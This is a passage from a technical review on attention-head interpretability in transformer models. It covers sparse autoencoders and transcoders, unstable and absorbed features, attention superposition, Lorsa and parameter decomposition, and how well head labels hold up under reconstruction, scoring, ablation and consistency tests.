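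Liu and colleagues also trained transcoders with a shared encoder and the same number of features. In the layers of ViT-B/16 that they studied, these left 7% to 9% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9% to 12% for separate encoders. But their features mixed contributions from many heads. The head that contributed most to a feature typically accounted for only 10% to 14% of it, when an even split would give 6% to 8%.

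This seems to conflict with the clear assignments in GPT-2 Small. One reason may be that Kissane and colleagues examined only the features with the largest share for each head, and the typical feature could be much more mixed. The transcoders for CLIP also have many more features active at once. Another approach, Lorsa, replaces the layer's heads with a larger set of sparse ones.

Liu and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the images that most strongly activate each head's features are, and scored the head accordingly. Features for objects had similar images, such as a set of mallards, while the images for writing features, including product labels and watermarks, had little in common except text. A low score therefore suggests a head that detects text. With a shared encoder, the scores predicted which heads mattered under attack much less accurately. Their rank correlation with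 the measured effects fell from 0.71 to 0.49 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H/14.

They then made the low-scoring heads ignore the image patches. On photographs of objects with misleading words on sticky notes, average accuracy over five versions of CLIP rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell by one percentage point. This is strong evidence that the chosen heads carry text, but like the removal of location heads with TextSpan, it doesn't test the labels of individual features. A simpler score, computed directly from gradients on images with added text, also ranked the heads well without the dictionary, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.40. However, the dictionary doesn't need such images.

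### Different runs find different features

The random weights an autoencoder starts from affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. With 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders varied more between runs than those trained with the penalty on activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to split up the vectors, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

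A label from a single run may therefore be an accident of that run. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. They found, in partial defence of such labels, that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

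Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features are not just noise. If a head writes the hour as a point on a clock face, one run might learn features for 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another for 2, 6 and 10. None of the labels would match, but both dictionaries would describe the same plane. In such cases the plane is the reproducible result, much as with singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal.

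Good performance doesn't guarantee that a dictionary's features are reproducible, according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A practical response is to train several dictionaries and rely most on the labels that recur.

Conclusions about whole heads may also be more stable than the features behind them. When Liu and colleagues retrained their dictionaries for ViT-B/16 from two other random starting points, the head rankings correlated at 0.989 or higher. But in the image encoder of InternVL3.5, the heads selected in the deepest layer overlapped by only 25% between two runs, and suppressing the selected heads had no noticeable effect there.

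### General features with gaps

The penalty on activations can also stop a general feature from activating on inputs that a narrower feature covers. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes a feature for words that start with S. It may activate on 95% of these words but not on an arbitrary 5%, because features for those particular words activate instead.

Training encourages this because the loss is lower when the general "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "the word short" is the direction (0, 1), so that the vector for "short" is (1, 1). Two separate features rebuild this vector with activations of 1 each, which adds a penalty of 2λ to the loss. A single feature along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds it equally well with an activation of 1.41, which adds a penalty of only 1.41λ.

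*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains how to measure such gaps. If a general feature misses three of ten cases and other features cover them, the absorption score is 30%. The measurement requires a concept whose cases are easy to list, such as first letters, so it is hard to apply to a head that tracks something like justification.

Because of absorption, a coefficient of zero in a labelled basis is poor evidence that the labelled information is absent. On a passage about France, a head may write information about countries while the "country" feature has a coefficient of zero, because a "France" feature includes that information.

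Changing the size of the dictionary replaces one error with another. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a feature for punctuation can split into features for commas, full stops and question marks as the dictionary grows, until no feature represents punctuation in general. With too few features, correlated concepts merge instead. In a toy experiment in *Feature Hedging* (2025), one concept occurred in a fifth of the cases where another did, and never without it. An autoencoder with a single feature learned a mixture of the two. The mixture's cosine similarity with the rarer concept was about a quarter of its similarity with the more common one.

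The weights can help distinguish these errors. *Feature Hedging* reports that merging affects the encoder and decoder in roughly the same way, whereas absorption makes them differ. A feature whose encoder and decoder directions differ may therefore have hidden gaps from absorption.

Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to fix this. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the vectors on its own, so the smallest has to keep general features that work without the more specific ones. But merging is also most likely when the inner dictionary is very small.

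### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

The "board" feature's strong activations almost always fit its label, but many of its weak ones don't. Kissane and colleagues suggest several causes. Their automatic check missed loose repetitions that a person would count. The dictionary has about 16,000 features for a model with some 50,000 tokens, so concepts without their own feature may appear as weak combinations of other features. And if the model's own features overlap, some interference is unavoidable.

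Their main reply is to weight each activation by its strength, since stronger activations add more to the output. Most of the "board" feature's total then comes from cases that fit the label. This supports the label well as a summary of what the feature adds, but it helps less in interpreting a weak activation on a particular input.

The feature missed only 68 cases of the pattern in a million tokens. In all of them, "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because a stronger repetition pointed to another token.

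A feature's strongest examples also depend on the inputs available, as Liu and colleagues found with their text features. On ordinary photographs, the top images for a text feature contained many kinds of writing. When the researchers added words from a list of 100 to a set of images, 69% of the text features in one layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word on at least half of their top ten images. An analyst might label a feature "writing" based on the ordinary photographs, but label it with a particular word based on the images with added words.

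Even the label "writing" may be too specific for some heads. Liu and colleagues ranked heads by how much their features depended on a strip of text added to each image. In ViT-B/16, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking as real words, with a correlation of 0.98, so the heads seem to detect the look of text rather than its meaning. A plain or blank strip also predicted the heads' effects under attack nearly as well as real words, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.57, so some of the model's text heads may respond to borders of any kind. In the larger ViT-H/14, strips without text predicted the effects much less well, so the label "writing" is better supported there.

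## When a direction is written by several heads

A labelled basis can describe one head correctly and still mislead readers about what its layer does. The residual stream receives the sum of the heads' outputs, and one head may add a component only because another head cancels it.

### Two heads that cancel

Suppose a layer has two heads, and let "snow" be the direction (1, 0) and "crowd" the direction (0, 1). The strength $s$ of the snow varies from picture to picture, and both heads add multiples of $s$.

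| | Output | Variance along "snow" | Variance along "crowd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | $s$(1, 2) | 20% | 80% |
| Head B | $s$(1, −2) | 20% | 80% |
| Sum | $s$(2, 0) | 100% | 0% |

TextSpan would choose "crowd" as the first label for both heads, although the layer as a whole never writes in that direction. If an analyst keeps only one label per head, the labelled parts are $2s$ and $-2s$ of "crowd", which sum to zero. The layer's entire output is in the "snow" direction, and it is left in the two remainders.

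With two labels per head, the description is exact, and the coefficients across heads sum to $2s$ for "snow" and zero for "crowd". A reader would be misled only by interpreting each head's labels separately.

Ablating head A alone would seem to confirm, mistakenly, that it is a crowd head. Setting its output to zero changes the sum from $s$(2, 0) to $s$(1, −2), so the amount of "crowd" changes by $2s$ and the amount of "snow" by only $s$. Ablating both heads would show that together they write only snow. Some of the CLIP heads without a clear role may also have one that appears only in combination with other heads.

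### More operations than heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer carries out more separate attention operations than it has heads. Each operation would be spread over several heads, and each head would take part in several operations.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes an early toy model from Anthropic that was meant to produce this effect. It uses skip-trigrams, which are rules that predict a token from the current token and one earlier token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier, the rules predict "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". A head's value–output matrix receives only the source token, "keep", so one head must add the same mixture of "mind" and "bay" in both cases, though the strength can differ. If there are more rules for "keep" than heads, the model may have to combine heads.

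A commenter on the post objects that researchers may see superposition because they have misunderstood the model's algorithm. If the model doesn't work with skip-trigrams, it is no surprise that each skip-trigram seems to be spread over several heads.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports a simpler toy model. The researchers generated five attention operations, each with its own attention pattern $A_i$ and value–output matrix $W_i$, and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with two heads. The model learned a pair of numbers $m_i$ for each operation, which set how much of it went into each head. The same numbers mixed the patterns and the matrices. Multiplying this out, the two heads together compute

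$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i\, W_j\, x$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the five intended operations. In the other terms, the attention pattern of one operation moves the information that belongs to another. These other terms would vanish if the five pairs $m_i$ were all at right angles to each other, but a plane can contain at most two such directions.

After training, the five pairs formed a geometric arrangement much like the one that features form when they share too few dimensions. This tended to happen only when the value–output matrices were sparse (mostly zeros), which makes sense because an unwanted term does no harm when it moves nothing. The researchers supplied the attention patterns, so the experiment shows that sharing heads can be useful but doesn't show that language models learn to do it.

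### Anthropic's wider replacement layer

If a layer packs many operations into a few heads, one remedy is to train a wider layer with a head for each operation. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report an attempt at this in *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Their replacement layer has many heads and learns to reproduce the output of the original attention layer from the same input. To keep each new head simple, they tried various penalties, and preferred one of the form

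$$\sum_{\text{heads}} \big(\|W_{QK}\|_* \, \|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This penalty favours splitting unrelated rules but keeping a single complex operation together. Take $\beta = 0.75$ and two unrelated skip-trigrams, each of which adds 1 to both sums. In one head they cost $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} \approx 2.83$, and in two separate heads they cost 1 + 1 = 2. Now take an induction head that needs two directions to find the right source and two more to copy from it. It also costs 2.83. Splitting the copying between two heads would require both to find the source, at a total cost of $2 \times (2 \times 1)^{0.75} \approx 3.36$.

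The method partly worked. Some of the new heads implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, which the researchers attribute to the training. They had difficulty running large numbers of heads efficiently, and they had many settings to choose with no clear measure for comparing them. They still think the approach could probably work, though not easily.

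They then turned to a simpler design, the multi-token transcoder, which borrows the attention patterns of the original heads. An encoder computes a feature's activation $f_j$ at each source position. The feature then moves to position $i$ along its own mixture of the heads' patterns,

$$f_i' = \sum_{h} c_h \sum_j A^{h}_{ij}\, f_j$$

and a decoder turns the result into a direction in the residual stream. The numbers $c_h$ show how much the feature relies on each head. With 100,000 features per transcoder on an 18-layer model, many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s.

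To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders in which each feature was tied to a single head. These usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error as transcoders whose features could mix heads. Their features also looked worse, and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. A feature that can mix heads has more parameters, which could account for some of the difference in error. But the extra parameters alone seem less likely to make features easier to interpret, so the comparison is moderately good evidence for attention superposition.

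Even a whole layer may be too small a unit of analysis. In the same model, Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error.

None of the simpler methods explains why a head attends where it does. The researchers tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of matching features in the queries and keys, but about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. When features could contribute to several heads' patterns, many of the other features cancelled out, half raising attention scores and half lowering them. Learned dictionaries can evidently contain the same kind of cancellation that makes heads hard to label.

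### Lorsa: thousands of heads with one direction each

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement layer that did work on real language models. They call it Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. Each of its heads, here called units to avoid confusion with the original heads, writes along a single direction $w_o$. Its activation at position $i$ is one number,

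$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

where $w_v$ is the direction that the unit takes from each source, and the unit adds $z_i\, w_o$. At each position only the $K$ units with the largest activations contribute. Training minimises the squared difference between their sum and the original layer's output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
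| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate attention patterns | 96 | 256 |

The units in the last row share query and key matrices in groups of 64 or 128, so thousands of units have at most a few hundred attention patterns. He et al. acknowledge that such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head with a sparsity rule added. Giving the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads made the reconstruction much worse.

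The shared patterns differ modestly from the original ones. When He and colleagues fixed the query and key matrices at the original values, 12.4% of the variance remained unexplained, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned them from scratch.

#### What the units do

Some units are narrower versions of heads that researchers had already described. One unit in layer 5 of Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". Heads 0 and 7 of that layer, both induction heads, contribute to it almost equally. Someone who studied either head alone would see part of the "you" operation mixed with induction for other words.

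In Llama-3.1-8B, a family of units handles arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the last position. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and another for numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so the three labels together identify the number, although no single label does. Three more units identify 62 in the same way.

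He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads each unit draws on in Pythia-160M. They expressed the heads' outputs in terms of the units' outputs, then counted how many heads it took to account for 90% of each unit. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and an eighth from more than three. The paper's main text puts the share of units spread over several heads at only about 25%, which doesn't match this analysis. By either figure, a substantial share of units can't be fully described by analysing one head at a time.

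#### Lorsa compared with sparse autoencoders

Like the autoencoders that Kissane and colleagues trained on concatenated head outputs, a Lorsa layer uses a few directions from a large dictionary at a time. But Lorsa computes its activations from the attention layer's input, so each unit's own computation shows which source tokens contributed and through which attention pattern. For an autoencoder feature, these contributions must be traced through all the original heads.

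To compare how easy the two are to interpret, He and colleagues had GPT-4o explain a unit or feature from its strongest examples, then use the explanation to predict activations on other text. GPT-4o did the same for the contributions of source tokens. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3, and about the same in 15. Scores for both fell in deeper layers.

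Autoencoders of the same size reconstruct the output more accurately than Lorsa, as expected, since they receive that output as their input. The two methods' errors tend to occur on the same tokens and point in similar directions, and most of the units or features in both never activate. Lorsa's main advantage is therefore the link to the source tokens, not clearer labels. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa units with transcoders for the MLPs.

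### Splitting the weights across heads

Replacement layers imitate a model's attention with different machinery. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces that they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^T$$

Each subcomponent has an input direction $v_c$ and an output direction $u_c$, like a pair of singular vectors. Unlike singular vectors, subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular and can outnumber the matrix's dimensions.

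Training is designed to find subcomponents that the model needs only occasionally. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant ones, both at random and in combinations chosen to do the most damage, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. This is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both may leave the predictions unchanged, but removing only one will change them, so both count as important.

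Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They found about 10,000 subcomponents that were ever important, about 205 of them at any one position. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71, compared with 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place and 2.94 to 3.02 with only the important ones, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached a loss that low after only 8% to 12% of its training. The split is therefore far from perfect, and a long enough search also found harmful combinations that destroyed the model's predictions.

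#### Subcomponents that span heads

The matrices for a layer's six heads are usually stacked into one, so a subcomponent can act on several heads at once. For the output matrix, $u_c$ is a direction in the residual stream, and $v_c$ has a slice $v_c^h$ for each head. If $r_h$ is head $h$'s weighted sum of values, the subcomponent adds

$$\Big(\sum_h v_c^h \cdot r_h\Big)\, u_c$$

which is exactly one direction written by several heads. One such subcomponent in the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues call layer 1 is active in the titles and introductions of texts, particularly scientific papers.

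In that layer, 15 subcomponents were ever important for the queries, 48 for the keys, 226 for the values and 97 for the output. None of the query or key subcomponents was confined to one head, and most had some weight in all six. The value and output subcomponents were similarly spread out. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence, since a subcomponent can have weights in a head without doing anything important there. Some subcomponents are also quite concentrated, such as a query subcomponent for verbs like "is" and "seems", which lies mostly in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5 and almost nothing elsewhere.

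#### Attending to the previous token

Attention to the previous token is the clearest case of heads sharing work. Several heads in this layer attend to recent tokens, although an analyst would normally call head 1 the previous-token head because it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Each pair of subcomponents makes its own contribution to a head's attention score:

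$$(v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^{h} \cdot R_{\tau}\, u_{c'}^{h}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

Here $c$ is the query subcomponent, $c'$ is the key subcomponent, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. Only the middle factor differs between heads. For this pair, it favours short distances in several heads.

Removing one query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly, while removing any other made no visible difference. This is strong evidence that the heads share one mechanism for attending to recent tokens.

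The same query subcomponent also interacts with another key subcomponent, which is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. Head 1 is one of these heads, so the name "previous-token head" describes only part of what it does.

However, the heads don't seem to move the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads read from and write to, and found that these overlap little more than random subspaces do. The previous-token case therefore shows several heads jointly determining where to attend, not each writing part of the same direction, so separate labels for their outputs could still be correct. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the term "superposition" here because they reserve it for layers that perform more operations than the number of heads they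 use.

### Reasons to keep labelling single heads

Heads are built into the architecture. Each head has its own softmax, and its output always lies in a subspace fixed by its weights. A learned unit, by contrast, depends on a training objective, a dictionary size and a random starting point. Kadem and Zheng point out that heads compute their attention independently, so a researcher can switch one off while the others in its layer keep working. Switching off a head takes no training and introduces no reconstruction error, whereas Lorsa left about 11% of the variance unexplained.

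Many heads also have understandable roles. Jermyn and colleagues found that induction features relied mainly on heads already known for induction. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which uses another form of parameter decomposition, describes familiar roles for individual heads in the Mary and John task. In one early head, pieces active on "John" account for most of the attention from the repeated name to its first occurrence, and removing them suppresses that attention.

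Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe an example from Claude Haiku 3.5. When the model has to say whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another group does so if they don't. The same heads behave similarly for sums such as 18+5=23. Scaling up the output of a single head from either group was enough to reverse the model's answer. A label such as "these two things don't fit" seems justified for a head in the second group.

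Their work also shows that one head may matter little. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text, they had to change the attention of roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. They suspect that other heads compensate, because they had to change fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. They also don't expect the heads in their examples to have only one role.

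Kamath and colleagues keep the heads but label directions that all of them share. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, then calculate how much each head contributes to the effect of one feature on another in the next layer. If the features have directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ and activations $a_s$ and $a_t$, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^T\, W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, A^{h}$$

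where $A^h$ is its attention weight between the two positions. In the snow example, this would credit heads A and B with half of the effect on "snow" each. It would also show equal and opposite contributions to "crowd", so an analyst could see the cancellation before naming either head.

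## How to test whether a label is right

The statement "this head writes snow" combines three claims:

- A small set of directions captures most of what the head adds.
- The word "snow" describes one of those directions.
- The model uses that direction as information about snow.

These claims need separate tests because any of them can be true while the others are false. Swapping the names of two directions doesn't change how well the directions fit the head's outputs. A name can also describe its direction accurately even if that direction accounts for only 2% of the head's output, or if nothing else in the model depends on it.

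### Whether the directions capture the output

Reconstruction tests whether a head's outputs can be rebuilt from the chosen directions. It is measured by the variance explained or by how well the model performs with the rebuilt outputs. Neither measure uses the labels, so TextSpan's directions could preserve nearly all of CLIP's accuracy even if many of the sentences labelling them were wrong.

A good fit doesn't show that the directions match the model's own features either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these vectors, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were far more common than others, all four explained 71% of the variance.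 But one kind, TopK, recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all among the most common.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task is possible. A variant called BatchTopK still found only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. One autoencoder explained 85% of the variance after normal training, 58% with its directions frozen at random values, and 79% when the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

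That third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions may have learned a good deal. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen version is the cleaner control, and normal training clearly beats it on reconstruction.

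### Whether the label describes the direction

If a label is right, an analyst should be able to use it to predict which inputs have a large coefficient. The coefficient is a single number per input, like a neuron's activation, so methods for scoring neuron descriptions apply to it.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. The six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

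| Label | Active images that fit the label | Fitting images that are active | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The overlap score is the number of images where the direction is active and the label fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Someone who looks only at the active images can't tell whether "pet" or "animal" is the better label, because both fit every one of them. The usual way to check a head's label, looking at the images with the highest coefficients, has the same weakness.

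Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring a label. They randomly removed half of the cases that a correct label covers, or added an equal number of false ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap score, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve. Accuracy failed because most concepts are rare, so a label can be wrong about many of its cases and still be right about nearly all inputs.

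Even correlation failed when half of the test examples were those with the strongest activations and the other half were random, a common way to save money. Oikarinen and colleagues also say that the inputs used to score a label should be separate from those used to find it.

Labels do much worse than their top examples suggest when they are tested across the whole range of activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid people to judge whether labels fitted images from across that range. They compared five labelling methods on 200 neurons in two vision models. The best method's labels had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activations, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance.

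Rater errors probably lowered that figure. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images contain a concept, a rater with this error rate correctly marks 87 of them and wrongly marks 1,287 others. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but not perfectly. Neurons may also be harder to label than directions an analyst has chosen for their meaning.

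### Whether the model uses the direction as labelled

A label can describe what activates a direction without describing what the direction does. For example, a direction might respond to "Paris" and make "France" more likely as the next word. Partly for this reason, *FADE* (2025) gives each label four scores. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), three of them concern the texts that activate the direction. The fourth, faithfulness, compares the label with text that the model writes while the direction is amplified or removed.

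The most common intervention on a head is to remove it entirely, which removes all its functions at once. If an analyst labelled head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small "web addresses" and tested the removal only on web addresses, they would see the expected drop in performance but miss that the head also copies digits.

Inverting a head's sign, as Head Pursuit does, can also give later layers vectors that the head never produces, so the result may reflect how those layers respond to unfamiliar input. The head in the first section with outputs of (5, 1), (1, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 0) has an average output of (3, 1), and its outputs typically lie about 1.6 from that average. Setting them to zero moves the average by 3.2, or twice the typical distance, while multiplying them by −1 moves it by 6.3, or four times that distance. Inverting random heads controls for the effect of unfamiliar input only if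 their average outputs are about as large as that of the head being tested.

Because CLIP uses cosine similarity, removing a head can leave an image's similarity to a label unchanged even if the head supplied much of the dot product. Suppose an image representation is (4, 3) and "snow" is the direction (1, 0), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8. A head that contributed (2, 1.5) supplied half of the dot product with "snow", but removing it leaves (2, 1.5), and the cosine similarity is still 0.8.

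Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, derive an approximate correction. Leaving out a positive scaling factor, the effect of a component on the score is

$$R_j \propto a_j\left(\cos(v_j, t) - y\,\cos(v_j, x)\right)$$

Here $v_j$ is the component's direction, $a_j$ its activation, $t$ the text vector, $x$ the image representation, and $y$ the cosine similarity between $t$ and $x$. In the snow example, both terms in brackets are 0.8, so the effect is zero.

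To compare ways of ranking components, Dreyer and colleagues deleted sparse autoencoder features from CLIP's final layer one after another and tracked the model's score for the text. A better ranking makes the score fall sooner, so the average score across deletions is lower. The average was about 17 when they ranked features by effects of this kind, 20 when they ranked them only by how well each feature's direction matched the text, and more than 25 when they deleted them in random order.

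They also searched for components that strongly affected a prediction but matched none of the expected labels, and found hundreds. Many were related to words with several meanings, text in the image or quirks of the dataset. A list of sensible labels can therefore leave out something that drives the prediction.

Editing single features is a more precise test than removing a head, but it can also succeed with poor directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an edit could make the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that people there speak French. Normally trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74, and those whose directions stayed near random scored about the same. Those with fully frozen random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. This may be partly because a training procedure chooses which of the 73,728 features to edit, so it can find a combination that works whatever the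 individual features mean.

### Consistency scores for CLIP heads

Some researchers have scored whole heads by how well their labels belong together. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models. They named five heads by hand, then had ChatGPT name the rest using those five as examples.

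The entanglement score measures how often heads share a name, and is zero if every head has a different name. The association score is the fraction of heads for which a human judges that at least three of the TextSpan descriptions fit the head's name.

| Model | Training | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
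| ViT-B/16 | OpenCLIP | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP | 0.343 | 0.562 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are generally easier to interpret. The numbers support this, although the paper says at one point that OpenAI's larger model is more entangled than its smaller ones. But the entanglement score depends on how broad the names are. If ChatGPT had called one head "greys" and another "bright colours" instead of both "colours", the score would have fallen without any change in the model. In the two smaller OpenCLIP models, the names fit so few heads that a shared name means little.

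*Pruning the Paradox* replaces manual judgement with three language models. ChatGPT again names each head, this time from the head's first five TextSpan descriptions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet then judge whether each description fits the name. The head's concept consistency score is the number of descriptions, from 0 to 5, that all three models judge to fit.

A head named "People" scores 5, with descriptions such as "Playful siblings" and "A photo of a woman". A head named "Professions" scores low because its descriptions include Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race and a leg.

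This score and the association score are hard to reconcile. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, Madasu and colleagues found at least three fitting descriptions for 44% of heads, compared with 75% when language models judged the fit. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, the language models judged all five descriptions to fit for 23% of heads, but the earlier judgement by hand found three or more that fitted for only 15%. Perhaps ChatGPT gave some heads different names the second time, or perhaps the language models accept looser fits, even when all three have to agree.

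The score is also based only on text, since the judges never see an image or a head output. Five descriptions can easily agree with one another even if they leave most of the head's output unexplained.

#### What happened when the heads were removed

*Pruning the Paradox* tests whether the score is related to the model's behaviour by comparing the effect of removing heads that score 5 with the effect of removing heads that score 0 or 1. It removes a head by setting its attention weights to zero.

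| Accuracy | Intact | High-scoring heads removed | Low-scoring heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI), CIFAR-100 | 68.2% | 51.7% | 65.4% |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI), Country-211 | 31.9% | 23.2% | 30.6% |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI), CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (OpenCLIP), CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 78.9% | 75.4% |

Removing high-scoring heads usually does more damage than removing low-scoring ones, but on CIFAR-10, removing the low-scoring heads did at least as much damage in three of the six models.

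The two groups also differ in size, with the shares reported for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 implying eight high-scoring heads and four low-scoring ones. On CIFAR-10, removing them led to losses of 4.4 and 2.1 points respectively, which is nearly the same per head. On Food-101, a dataset of dishes, the losses were 10.6 and 1.9 points, so the number of heads can't fully explain the difference there. Removing the high-scoring heads also did more damage than removing an equal number of random heads, averaged over five draws, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

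These results connect consistent labels with important heads, but don't test whether the labels are right. Removing the heads labelled with one concept at a time is more informative. In a ViT-B/16, removing the location heads lowered accuracy at identifying where photographs were taken, measured on Country-211, from 22.8% to 14.1%. Removing heads for unrelated concepts made little difference. The evidence for object heads is weaker. Removing them from a ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for location heads and 0.4 for colour heads.

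#### The findings on bias

*Pruning the Paradox* also reports that high-scoring heads contribute to social bias. The researchers used neutral prompts for 104 occupations to search for photographs of people, and measured how over-represented the most favoured race or gender was in the results. On the FairFace dataset, removing high-scoring heads lowered the race measure in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 64.6 to 55.6 and the gender measure from 40.2 to 38.2. On a second dataset, SocialCounterfactuals, the gender measure for ViT-B/32 fell from 4.05 to 1.22.

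Again there are exceptions. The race measure on FairFace rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, from 59.3 to 59.8, and the gender measure on SocialCounterfactuals rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in ViT-B/16. Several of the other changes are smaller than one point.

The larger problem is that the bias experiment includes no comparison with random or low-scoring heads. A model too damaged to connect people with occupations would return a more balanced set of photographs, so some of the reduction in bias may reflect lower performance. Heads for people plausibly carry stereotypes, but this experiment doesn't show that consistent labels identify the heads responsible.

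### How far to trust automated judges

Language models now write many labels and also score them. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of how well the models agree with people. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the concept consistency score, kappa was high, between 0.81 and 0.83, but the comparison covers only 100 descriptions and the human judge was one of the paper's authors.

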